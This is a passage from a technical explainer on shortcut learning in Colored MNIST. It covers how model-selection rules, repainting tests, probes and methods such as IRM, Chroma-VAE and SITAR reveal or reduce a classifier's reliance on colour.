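Greater reliance on colour always raises the validation score, so training-domain validation selects the candidate with the largest *c*. Each point gained in validation comes with a 6.5-point drop in the reversed environment.

This outcome isn't due to chance. DomainBed's pooled validation set has about 9,300 digits, so the standard error is roughly 0.4 points, far smaller than colour's ten-point advantage.

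Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leads to the same choice. With two training environments, it trains one network at a flip probability of 0.1 and tests it at 0.2, then does the reverse. A colour-only network scores 80% and 90%, an average of 85%, while a shape-only network averages 75%. Each network is tested in an environment it was not trained on, but colour and label are associated in the same direction in both environments. The procedure also gives IRM only one environment to train on, so IRM cannot use differences between environments.

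Zhang and colleagues varied the accuracy of each cue separately, and their results support this explanation. They trained on two environments of 25,000 digits each, selected networks by training-domain validation and measured accuracy on a reversed set. With the average colour-flip probability at its usual 0.15, accuracy fell markedly once label noise rose above 0.15. With label noise at its usual 0.25, accuracy rose once the average colour-flip probability passed 0.25. Both changes occurred where colour and shape were equally accurate in training, as the calculation predicts.

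The result also held with more training methods. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran twelve methods in DomainBed for *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*. With training-domain validation, all twelve scored between 9.7% and 10.5% in the reversed environment.

### What the average hides

DomainBed's summary table gives ERM a score of 52.0% on Colored MNIST, which is the mean of its scores on three tests: 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. The mean is near chance, but no network in the experiment scored close to it. In the first two tests ERM classified digits by shape almost as accurately as the label noise allows, and in the third it relied on colour.

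The two high scores come from easy tests. When the test environment has a flip probability of 0.1, training uses the environments at 0.2 and 0.9, where colour and label are associated in opposite directions. Their mean flip probability is 0.55, so the best rule based on colour is right for only 55% of the pooled images. When the test environment is at 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and colour gives no information about the label. A rule based on shape is right for 75% of images in both cases, so ordinary training learns shape and training-domain validation correctly selects models that use it. These two tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a method can resist a colour shortcut.

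Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation does much worse on the same two tests, probably because it penalises reliance on colour without finding a network that uses shape. Suppose the environments at 0.2 and 0.9 are available for training. A network trained only on the first learns the usual association and scores about 10% on the second, while one trained only on the second learns the opposite association and scores about 20% on the first. Shape is the weaker cue in each environment alone, so few settings produce a network that uses it. Since guessing scores 50%, the settings with the best average are then those under which the network hardly learns. After retraining, such settings would give accuracies close to the observed 46% to 50%.

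Averaging also shrinks the differences between training methods. Under oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 35.2 points in the reversed environment but by only 11.7 points on Colored MNIST as a whole, because the two methods score about the same on the easy tests. Across all seven datasets, the lead is only 0.3 points because IRM does worse than ERM on several collections of photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no training method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any selection method. Training methods could still differ greatly in how much they rely on colour, since this finding is about general performance on these datasets.

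### The dispute over oracle selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, because it requires access to the test environment, and a researcher with unlimited access could train on that environment. DomainBed uses separate images for selection and for the final score, so no network benefits from settings fitted to the digits it is scored on. But oracle selection still reveals the direction of the colour shift, which is the answer to the problem on this dataset.

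Zhang and colleagues make the same objection and say that most earlier papers on these methods used only oracle selection on Colored MNIST. In their own digit experiments, the methods outperformed ERM only when selection used the test environment. They suggest this may be why methods that do well on coloured digits did not do well on their medical data.

Oracle selection is useful because it shows what a training method can reach. IRM reached 65.2% with it, so at least some of its 20 settings produced networks that mostly ignored colour, which is not apparent from the 10.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore accept oracle results for methods that do not yet have a selection rule, if researchers label the results as such and limit access to the test environment. They regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete, since choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem.

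Choosing a model without the oracle still requires an assumption about the shift. The same two training environments could be followed by a test in which colour agrees with the label for 85% of images, or by one in which it agrees for 10%. A network that follows colour is the best choice in the first case and a very bad one in the second. The training data don't show which case will occur, so no rule that uses only those data can choose correctly in both. Using training-domain validation amounts to assuming the first case.

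*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. In every training environment, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one. In all other environments, the pairing is reversed. One cannot tell from the training data whether the task is to classify digits or colours.

Oracle selection estimates what a method can achieve with a given search and knowledge of the shift, while training-domain validation estimates what a user would achieve without that knowledge. An evaluator can test whether a finished classifier relies on colour by using fresh shifted images, regardless of how the classifier was selected. But the selection method matters when someone credits the result to the training method or expects to repeat it without shifted data.

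Oracle selection on a reversed set can also favour a candidate that uses colour in reverse over one that reads shape.

### Validation images that break the association

A researcher who expects colour to become unreliable, but does not know how, can make a validation set in which colour predicts the label poorly. If colour agrees with the label for a share *v* of the validation images, a classifier that follows colour is right with probability *v*, one that follows colour in reverse is right with probability 1 − *v*, and one that follows shape is right with probability 0.75. Shape is the best single cue when *v* is between 0.25 and 0.75. At *v* = 0.5, both colour rules do no better than guessing, and a few hundred images are enough to tell a shape-only candidate from a colour-only one.

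Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on intensive-care records instead of digits. They used data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. In place of colour, they added a false feature to each record, which was a copy of the outcome that they flipped with a set probability. In the version with the strongest association, the flip probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three training environments, 0.5 in the validation environment and 0.9 in the test environment.

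The table gives results as AUROC, the ranking score called AUC earlier, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Mean flip probability in training | Training | Selected on training environments | Selected on the validation environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ERM | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 0.1 | IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| 0.3 | ERM | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | IRM | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 0.5 | ERM | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | IRM | 0.862 | 0.868 |

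Selecting models with the validation environment helped most when the false feature was most misleading. At a mean flip probability of 0.1, it raised ERM's accuracy by 0.373, and IRM then beat ERM by only 0.055. Better selection closed about two thirds of the gap between ERM and a version trained without the false feature, which scored 0.871.

Selection can find a good network only if the search has produced one. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the patients' admission weight and made its average depend on the outcome. In one of the strongest versions, selecting with the validation environment raised ERM's average score from 0.209 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.181 across five repetitions. The researchers note that they expected the validation environment to help because they designed it to lie between training and test.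 A hospital that doesn't know which feature will mislead its model could not design such an environment.

Another option is to score each combination of label and colour separately and select by the worst of these group accuracies. The size of each group then has no effect, so an ordinary validation set can serve without repainting if it has enough colour-conflicting images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, choose both hyperparameters and stopping times in this way. On a two-class Colored MNIST with four groups, they report these accuracies:

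| Training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| Their own method | 73.6% | 75.1% |

Group DRO trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest. The new method extends Group DRO to allow for changes within groups. Both methods use the colour of each training image, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from model selection.

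Jo and colleagues describe the averages as weighted by the size of each group in training, but a network that relied on colour would then score far above 12.9%. That figure fits a reversed test set, where such a network gets the 10% of aligned images right and almost all the others wrong.

Selecting a model by its worst-group accuracy guards against changes in how common each group is, but not against other changes. Jo and colleagues also tested networks after rotating the red images with label 1, a minority group in training, by 90° in the test set only. Worst-group accuracy fell to 65.9% for Group DRO and 71.8% for the new method. For LISA, which mixes training images from different groups, it fell from 73.3% to 42.9%. An unrotated validation set would not reveal this failure.

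### Selection from the training environments alone

If no such validation images are available, differences between the training environments can still provide evidence against colour. Ye and colleagues propose selecting networks with high validation accuracy and low variation, where variation measures how much a feature's distribution changes between environments for a given label. For a feature φ and a set of environments *E*,

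$$\mathcal{V}(\phi, E) = \max_{y}\; \sup_{e,\,e' \in E}\; \rho\big(P(\phi^{e} \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\big)$$

Here φ*ᵉ* is the feature in environment *e*, and ρ is a distance between two distributions. One possible distance is total variation. For a feature with two values, this is how much the probability of either value differs between the distributions. In the two-colour recipe, 80% of images with label 1 are red in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the variation of colour is 0.1. The variation of shape is 0, because shape agrees with the label for 75% of images in both.

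Ye and colleagues also define informativeness, which measures how well a feature separates the labels in the environment where it separates them worst. With the same distance, colour scores 0.6 and shape 0.5. Colour is therefore more informative, but shape is more stable, so the choice depends on how heavily the rule penalises variation. For example, if a rule subtracts λ times the variation from the validation accuracy, a colour-only network scores 0.85 − 0.1λ and a shape-only network scores 0.75, so the rule selects shape only if λ is greater than 1.

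The training data cannot determine the right value of λ. When the reversed environment is included, the variation of colour grows from 0.1 to 0.8. Ye and colleagues describe such growth with an expansion function, which limits how much a feature can vary in unseen environments given how much it varies in training. This limit must shrink to zero as the training variation does. If both training environments had the same association, colour would not vary in training but would still change in the test, so no expansion function would exist. Ye and colleagues report that the models their criterion selects are more accurate in unseen environments than those the baselines select.

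Lyu and colleagues also combine accuracy with stability. They prove that, for a fixed classifier on top of the features, requiring a lower error on familiar data can never reduce the smallest achievable discrepancy between familiar and unseen environments, and may increase it. Their selection rule therefore minimises

$$L = \beta(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{discrepancy}}$$

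on the validation set, with α = 0.2 and β = 1. The discrepancy term compares the distributions of the network's features in different environments, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The rule also considers only candidates between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, so it excludes the very best fits to familiar data.

This rule improved accuracy in the reversed environment for nine of the twelve training methods, but only slightly. IRM's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 10.9%. The risk-extrapolation method of Krueger and colleagues did best, rising from 10.2% to 15.6%. By the limits used above, a network with that score still follows colour for at least 86% of images.

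A likely reason is that maximum mean discrepancy is usually applied to features without regard to the label. In the two-colour recipe, about half of the images are red in every environment, so a feature that records only colour has the same distribution everywhere and the discrepancy term does not penalise it. The feature's distribution differs between environments only when the images are separated by label, as in Ye and colleagues' definition of variation.

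Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing hyperparameters on a different dataset with several environments, an approach Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also discuss. For digits, a researcher might tune IRM's penalty on coloured pictures of clothing, using a reversed set of those pictures for selection, and then keep the setting fixed. This keeps the test digits out of the choice, but it only works if the best setting is similar for both datasets.

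### What to disclose

Anyone publishing a score should describe the images used to select the model, including how often colour agreed with the label. If those images came from the test distribution, the score is an oracle result, and readers should compare it only with other oracle results. The final score should be measured on different images from those used for selection.

The report should also state how many settings and checkpoints were tried for each method, and the ranges searched. DomainBed, for example, samples IRM's penalty weight on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000. A researcher who narrows such a range after seeing scores on the reversed-colour test set has used the test set, even if the final choice is based on training-domain validation. The baselines need the same search effort, because a new method can otherwise beat ERM through better tuning alone, without relying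 less on colour.

Researchers should state what they repeated to get their error bars. The 2019 IRM result comes from ten runs with the same setting, whereas DomainBed repeats the whole search three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and gives the standard error of the three results. Researchers should also report accuracy for each test environment alongside any average.

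This statement of DomainBed's IRM result would give enough detail: "IRM reached 65.2 ± 0.8% accuracy in the reversed environment when the best of 20 random settings was selected at the final checkpoint using separate images from that environment, and 10.1 ± 0.2% when the selection used the training environments. The figures are means and standard errors over three repetitions of the full search."

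## Checking that a good score comes from ignoring colour

A classifier that ignores colour and recognises shapes well will score well on every colour-shifted test set that leaves the strokes legible. But a good score on one shifted set doesn't prove that a classifier ignores colour, because it may be using colour in a way that does no harm on that set. For example, one of Galstyan and colleagues' networks classified about 80% of digits correctly in new colours but only 34% when the familiar colours were swapped among the digits. A permuted set like this can also fail to reveal colour use if it never gives a digit the colour of another digit with a similar shape.

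### Repainting every test digit

An evaluator can test for colour use directly by changing a digit's colour and nothing else:

1. Take held-out digits and paint each one in every training colour, with the same stroke and brightness.
2. Run the classifier on all the versions and save its answers.
3. Count the digits for which the answers are not all the same. Their share is the change rate.
4. Compute the accuracy on the same images, both overall and for each pairing of digit and colour.

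If *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*) is the classifier's answer for digit *i* in colour *z*, the change rate for *n* digits is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(z) \neq \hat{y}_i(z') \text{ for some colours } z, z'\big]$$

A colour-only classifier that has learned ten pairings of digit and colour has a change rate of 100%, and a shape-only classifier has a rate of 0%. A classifier that gives every image the same answer also has a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the accuracy. Label noise does not affect the change rate because its calculation uses no labels.

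Two hypothetical classifiers, P and Q, are tested on 10,000 digits, 1,000 per class. Each classifier misreads 500 digits, and its wrong answer for each of them is the same in every colour. P makes no other errors. Q mislabels another 2,400 digits, but only when they have the colour of a lookalike: a 4 in the colour of the 9s, a 3 in the colour of the 5s, a 1 in the colour of the 7s, or the reverse.

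| Test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, permuted colours, no lookalikes swapped | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, permuted colours, all lookalikes swapped | 95% | 71% |
| Accuracy over all ten colours | 95% | 92.6% |
| Change rate | 0% | 24% |

P and Q have the same accuracy on the first permuted set, although colour can change Q's answer for almost a quarter of the digits. Averaging over all ten colours lowers Q's accuracy by only 2.4 points, because Q misclassifies each affected digit in only one of the ten colours. Every digit whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one colour, so the change rate can be at most ten times the error rate. A classifier with 95% accuracy over all ten colours can therefore have any change rate from 0% to 50%.

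The wrong answers help to explain a high change rate. If a 4 shown in the colour of the 9s is classified as a 9, the classifier is probably relying on colour. If it is classified as a 6, the classifier may be worse at recognising shapes in that colour. A control network trained on randomly coloured digits gives a baseline for such errors. The training colours are the best ones to start with, because new colours would mix the effect of a colour shortcut with that of unfamiliar input.

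A colour change can also alter a classifier's confidence without altering its answer. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) measures how a concept such as colour affects a classifier's output by comparing versions of an image that differ in that concept. It uses the ten-colour digits of Kim and colleagues, with seven levels of variation in shade. A generative network draws each test digit in the other colours. Colour tended to affect ResNet-100, a very deep network, more than a simple convolutional network. The generative network may alter the stroke along with the colour. An experimenter can avoid this by repainting the original MNIST image.

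### Limits on the change rate from published accuracies

A reader who has only a paper's accuracies can still put limits on the change rate if the data have two colours and two labels. For a share *f* of the digits, the classifier's answer follows colour as in training. For a share *v*, it follows colour in reverse, and for the rest it is the same in red and green. In the two-colour recipe, the digits with a constant answer contribute equally to accuracy on aligned and on conflicting images, so

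$$A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{conflicting}} = f - v \qquad\qquad R = f + v$$

The change rate is at least as large as the gap between the two accuracies. It can be larger because answers that follow colour and answers that go against it cancel out in the gap.

For the IRM network of Arjovsky and colleagues, the gap was about 5 points, but the change rate could be much higher. The network can be right at most 75% of the time on digits with a constant answer, so its accuracies of 70.8% and 66.9% allow *f* to be as high as 0.146 and *v* as high as 0.094. The two accuracies are therefore consistent with any change rate from about 5% to about 24%, if we take the training accuracy at face value. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the network is closer to invariance than the ERM network but not perfectly invariant, particularly at its most extreme outputs.

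If colour agrees with the label for a share *r* of the familiar images and 1 − *r* of the reversed ones, the upper limit has a simple form:

$$R \le 3 - 2\,(A_{\text{in}} + A_{\text{reversed}})$$

A classifier that ignores colour and reads every digit correctly scores 75% on both sets, so the limit is zero. For a classifier that scores 70% on both, the limit is 20%, although misreading digits could explain those scores without any reliance on colour.

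### Counterfactual Frequency tables

The same kind of edit can help to find a shortcut that nobody planted. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, divide each image into labelled segments, such as grass or a watermark. They edit one segment at a time by blurring it, recolouring it or filling it with something else, and run the classifier again. If the predicted class changes, they call the edited image a counterfactual. The Counterfactual Frequency of a segment label *l* is the number of times that editing a segment with that label changes the prediction:

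$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{label}(S_x^j) = l \;\text{ and }\; g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\big]$$

Here *S*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>*j*</sup> is segment *j* of image *i*<sub>*x*</sub>, *c*<sub>*x*</sub> is the class predicted for the original image, and *g* is the class predicted after the edit.

Hinns and Martens gave the background of each digit class its own colour. A small convolutional network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test images. They then changed each background to the colour of the next class, so a 3 got the colour of the 4s. Their table lists the background with a frequency of 100% for all ten digits.

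The paper does not state what the percentages for digits are shares of, and its formula defines only a count. If 100% means all the images, the network changed its answer every time and relied on colour as heavily as a classifier can. But some of the paper's other tables give shares of all the counterfactuals found. If the digit figure is also a share of counterfactuals, it would be 100% even if only a few images had changed class, because each image had only one segment, the background.

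Testing each image in only one new colour can also miss a shortcut. For example, giving every digit the next class's colour never paints a 4 in the colour of the 9s, a 3 in the colour of the 5s or a 1 in the colour of the 7s, so the hypothetical classifier Q would pass this test without changing any answers.

The share of predictions that change after an edit can depend heavily on which images are counted. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horse and zebra photographs. Editing the watermark changed the prediction for 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for editing trees. Among images in which their program detected a watermark, the figure was 24.5%, the highest for any segment. A digit classifier that relies on colour only for the 7s would also have a low overall change rate, so the evaluator should report the rate for each digit class as well.

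Hinns and Martens contrast their tables with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. A saliency map of a coloured digit might highlight the background, but it would not show that the prediction depended on the background's colour.

### Chroma-VAE and its controls

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, combine accuracy tests with a check inside the network. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to redraw the image from them. For digits, they split a list of 32 numbers into a small part of 8 and a large part of 24. Both parts help to redraw the image, but during training only the small part must also predict the label. Colour takes little space to store and predicts the label well, so it should end up in the small part. Yang and colleagues then train a new classifier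 on the large part alone. Their best classifier uses *k*-nearest neighbours, which gives each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar numbers.

They used the two-colour recipe with one training environment, where colour agreed with the label for 90% of images, and a reversed set, where it agreed for 10%.

| Classifier | Familiar colours | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
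| ERM | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Small part of Chroma-VAE | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Large part of Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Control trained on black-and-white images | 60.8% | 65.6% |

The two scores for the large part are almost equal and close to the shape-only limit of 75%. By the formula above, that part's change rate is at most about 10%, which is fairly strong evidence that the classifier mostly ignores colour.

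The control is less convincing. Yang and colleagues use it to show that, apart from its colours, the reversed set is no harder than the familiar one, so ERM's drop in accuracy comes from the shortcut. The control should also show how well a network can do without colour, but it scored 7 to 12 points below the method under test. Its accuracy was 65.6%, which, corrected for label noise, means it assigned about 81% of digits to the correct half, compared with 96% for the greyscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues. Beating this control therefore does not show that a classifier uses shape as well as it could.

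Yang and colleagues report only these two tests for digits. They added a neutral test in an experiment on recognising blond hair in photos of faces. In training, they put a blue patch on 90% of the photos with blond hair. The familiar test set has the patch on every photo with blond hair, the neutral set has no patches, and the reversed set has the patch on every photo without blond hair. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains another with more weight on the images the first one got wrong.

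| Classifier | Familiar | Neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| JTT | 99.6% | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, large part | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Invariant control | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

JTT beats Chroma-VAE on the neutral set but falls to 6.5% on the reversed one. Its neutral score alone would not have shown how strongly it relied on the patch.

The class balance may explain why a classifier that relies on the patch can still score well on the neutral set. *Shortcut Invariance* reports 2,660 blond pictures among the 19,962 in its test set from the same collection. With that mix, a classifier that looked only for the patch would answer "not blond" for every neutral picture and score about 87%. An uncorrelated set of digits with balanced classes does not have this weakness.

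Yang and colleagues also looked for colour inside the network. They flipped the colour of every training digit and measured how much each of the 32 numbers changed on average. Those in the large part changed less than those in the small part. The researchers also redrew digits after replacing one part with random noise. The new pictures had the original colour but not the digit when the small part was kept, and the original digit in either red or green when the large part was kept. Both results suggest that most of the colour information had moved to the small part, though some remained in the large one.

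### Colour that a network stores but does not use

How much the remaining colour matters depends on the classifier that uses the numbers. *Shortcut Invariance* reports, without giving figures, that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces *k*-nearest neighbours. It attributes this to the large part still containing the shortcut, but on a smaller scale. A number that varies little barely affects the distances that *k*-nearest neighbours compares, but a network can multiply that number by a large weight and so recover the colour.

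Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property of the input from another network's internal activations. If a probe can predict a digit's colour, colour is decodable from the activations. It does not follow that the network uses colour in its decisions. Suppose the last layer of a network receives one number for shape, *h*<sub>shape</sub>, and another for colour, *h*<sub>colour</sub>, and computes

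$$\text{score} = w_1 h_{\text{shape}} + w_2 h_{\text{colour}}$$

If *w*<sub>2</sub> is zero, a probe can still read the colour perfectly from *h*<sub>colour</sub>, but repainting the digit never changes the score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes similar results for human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

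Intervening on a model can show which of the information it stores it also uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into many features and ranks them by how well they match a probe and by how strongly they affect the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed the output much more often than removing the same number of random features, or of features that ranked high only for matching the probe. For coloured digits, recolouring the input is a simpler intervention, and it tests the whole network at once.

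A failed probe does not prove that colour is absent either. A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), so the network may still encode colour in a more complicated form and use it in later layers.

SITAR, the training method in *Shortcut Invariance*, relies on this distinction by leaving colour in the representation and training the classifier to be insensitive to it. It also starts from a variational autoencoder, and calculates the absolute correlation *v*<sub>*j*</sub> between each of the autoencoder's numbers *z*<sub>*j*</sub> and the label. During training, the method adds random noise to each number in proportion to *v*<sub>*j*</sub> and penalises the classifier if its output changes. For digits, the number with the highest correlation, about 0.72, mainly controlled colour, so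 it received the most noise.

For small noise of strength α, this amounts approximately to adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert^2$$

The derivatives form the Jacobian, which measures how fast the classifier's output *f* changes with each number. (The exact expression weights the derivatives by the curvature of the loss and adds a term for the curvature of *f*.) The penalty makes the output less sensitive to small changes in colour. Repainting a red digit green is a large change, so a low penalty does not guarantee a low change rate.

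*Shortcut Invariance* judges the method by accuracy on familiar and reversed colours, for several shares of colour-aligned training images:

| Aligned in training | ERM, familiar | ERM, reversed | SITAR, familiar | SITAR, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

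At 90%, the two accuracies imply that SITAR's change rate is at most about 13%. One of the paper's ablations (experiments that alter one component of the method) supports the view that lower sensitivity to colour caused the improvement. Adding the same amount of noise to every number, instead of more noise to those that correlate with the label, did not improve accuracy on reversed colours.

The result in the last row depends on SITAR's assumption that the cue most strongly correlated with the label is a shortcut. This is true for this dataset, but elsewhere the assumption could lead the method to suppress a useful feature. Even when colour carries no information, SITAR's accuracy is 4 to 6 points lower than ERM's.

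### Penalties that suppress the wrong features

Regularisation, which adds a penalty on a model's weights to the training loss, can also produce a good score without removing the shortcut. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025), colour always matches the label in the training images and never does in the test images. Hong and colleagues described each digit by three groups of 50 features. One group came from a network trained to predict the label on randomly coloured digits, and another from a network trained to predict colour. The third came from a ResNet-50 that had learned general image features from photographs. They fitted a linear model to all 150 features and compared four penalties:

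- L1 penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to leave only a few features in use.
- L2 penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them.
- EYE combines the two approaches to favour features that experts already know to be relevant.
- Causal effect regularisation penalises a feature more if it has less estimated effect on the label.

With a suitable strength, the penalties gave a good AUC on the reversed test set. For example, increasing the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. But L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights of the general image features close to zero, while the weights of the colour features still varied. These penalties had suppressed potentially useful features and left the model with some reliance on colour.

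Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good scores. The features from the label network may be enough to classify the digits, and the task may be so easy that colour's effect on the predicted probabilities rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model adds 5 points of evidence for the class indicated by shape and 1 point for the class indicated by colour. On the reversed set, the evidence from shape is 4 points stronger for every clear digit, so the AUC is perfect. Repainting a digit still changes the model's output by 2 points, and if a digit is so smudged that its shape provides only half a point of evidence, the model's answer follows colour. An evaluator should therefore record changes in the output as well as in the answer.

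The causal effect penalty did better, but Hong and colleagues had specified which features represented colour. They set the effect of those features to 0.001 and the effect of all the others to 1, to study the penalty separately from the problem of estimating effects. The result therefore shows how well the penalty works when the colour features are already known, and doesn't test whether it can find a shortcut.

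In experiments with artificial data, the researchers did the equivalent of repainting to measure how much a model relied on the shortcut. They gave the model 100 random values of the shortcut variable and took the standard deviation of its outputs, which is zero if the model ignores the shortcut. All the penalties worked when the shortcut was related only to causes of the outcome that the researchers had marked as known. When it was also related to unmarked causes, L1, L2 and EYE increased the model's reliance on it.

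L1 failed because the penalty was smaller for using the shortcut than for using the true causes. The outcome was 4*C*<sub>1</sub> − ½*C*<sub>2</sub> + *U*<sub>1</sub> + 2*U*<sub>2</sub>, where the *C*s are the marked causes and the *U*s the unmarked ones. In the training data, the shortcut was *S* = −½*C*<sub>2</sub> + *U*<sub>1</sub> + 2*U*<sub>2</sub>, so the outcome was also exactly 4*C*<sub>1</sub> + *S*. The penalty applied only to the weights of *U*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> and *S*. With all inputs on the same scale, it was 1 + 2 = 3 for the true causes and about 2.3 for the shortcut.

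A strong penalty can also remove the shortcut but make the model worse at the task. On a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words were the shortcut, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on those words but also made the predictions worse.

### Passing by removing colour in advance

The easiest way to pass a colour-shift test is to convert every image to grey before it reaches the network. If all the colours have the same brightness, copies of an image that differ only in colour become identical, so the change rate is zero whatever the training method. The resulting classifier ignores colour, and someone who needs a working digit reader should consider this approach, because which digit an image shows doesn't depend on its colour.

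However, this result comes from the greyscale conversion, not the learning method. Comparisons on coloured digits are usually meant to test whether a method can avoid a shortcut without information about what the shortcut is. With greyscale conversion, the experimenter has already identified the shortcut and removed it, so the greyscale network in the 2019 experiment is not a competitor to IRM.

Colour augmentation, which randomly repaints each training image every time it is used, has a similar effect. If red and green are equally likely, colour agrees with the label for 50% of training images instead of 85%. Shape agrees with the label for 75%, so it becomes the better cue, and ERM can learn it without any change to the training method. Hinns and Martens suggest augmenting the training data with the edits that expose a shortcut, which is a sensible repair for a classifier meant for use.

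Augmentation can also make the test less informative. If the experimenter knows that the test digits will be blue and yellow and paints some training digits in those colours, the test no longer measures a shift to new colours. Adjusting the range of colours until the score on the shifted set stops rising is a form of oracle selection. If the experimenter fixes the augmentation before seeing any shifted results and applies it to every method, the comparison is fair, but it covers only the reliance on colour that remains after augmentation.

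Methods differ in how much they learn about the shortcut from the experimenter:

| Approach | Information beyond images and labels |
|---|---|
| ERM | None |
| SITAR | None about colour, but it assumes that shortcuts correlate most strongly with the label |
| Chroma-VAE | None in training, but researchers can tune it by checking where colour is stored |
| IRM | The environment of each training image |
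| Group DRO | The colour of each training image |
| Greyscale conversion or random repainting | That colour is irrelevant |

For this reason, Yang and colleagues excluded from their comparison any method that needs group labels, several training environments or counterfactual examples. A paper that compares such methods should state what information each one was given.

An evaluator who suspects that a method was designed specifically for colour can add a different shortcut, such as a small white patch in the corner of images with one label. Greyscale conversion and random repainting leave the patch in place, so an ERM network trained with either can still learn to rely on it. The evaluator can then move the patch to images with the other label to test whether the training method can avoid a shortcut its designers did not remove.

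## Comparing published scores and applying them beyond digits

Many papers report accuracy on "Colored MNIST", but the datasets with that name differ in their classes, their label noise and how strongly colour is associated with the label. A score of 20% can therefore mean complete reliance on colour in one paper and only partial reliance in another.

### One name, several tasks

The test setup differs across five papers from 2025 and 2026. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, stays close to the 2019 setup, with the same two classes, 25% label noise and a test set that reverses the colour association, but colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in the first half of the training sequence and 60% in the second. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, keep the classes and the noise but vary the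 association between colour and label in training from 80% to 99%. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use only the digits 1 and 8. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts the ten digits into five pairs, each with its own colour. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, plot accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images and report no overall score.

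| Source | Classes and label noise | Colour agrees with label, training | Colour agrees with label, test | Score reported | Colour-only | Shape-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar | 0–4 and 5–9, 25% noise | 90%, then 60% | 10% | Accuracy | 10% | 75% |
| Park and colleagues | 0–4 and 5–9, 25% noise | 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% | 10% | Average; worst group | 10%; 0% | 75%; 75% |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 and 8, no noise | About 95% | About 56% | Average; worst group | 56%; 0% | Near 100% for both |
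| *Discovering Latent Groups* | Five pairs of digits, no noise | 99.5% | 20% (uncorrelated) | Average; worst group | 20%; 0% | Near 100% for both |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Digits with a majority colour | 99% | Scored by group | Aligned; conflicting | 100%; 0% | Equal for both |

The shares for Ye and colleagues differ from their stated 90% in training and 10% in the test. According to their counts, 6,398 of the 6,742 ones are red and 5,526 of the 5,851 eights are green, so 94.7% of the training images are aligned. This is consistent with the stated 90% if that is the probability that an image's colour copies its label and the other images get a random colour, since half of those match by chance. On the same reading, the stated 10% means that 55% of the test images are aligned.

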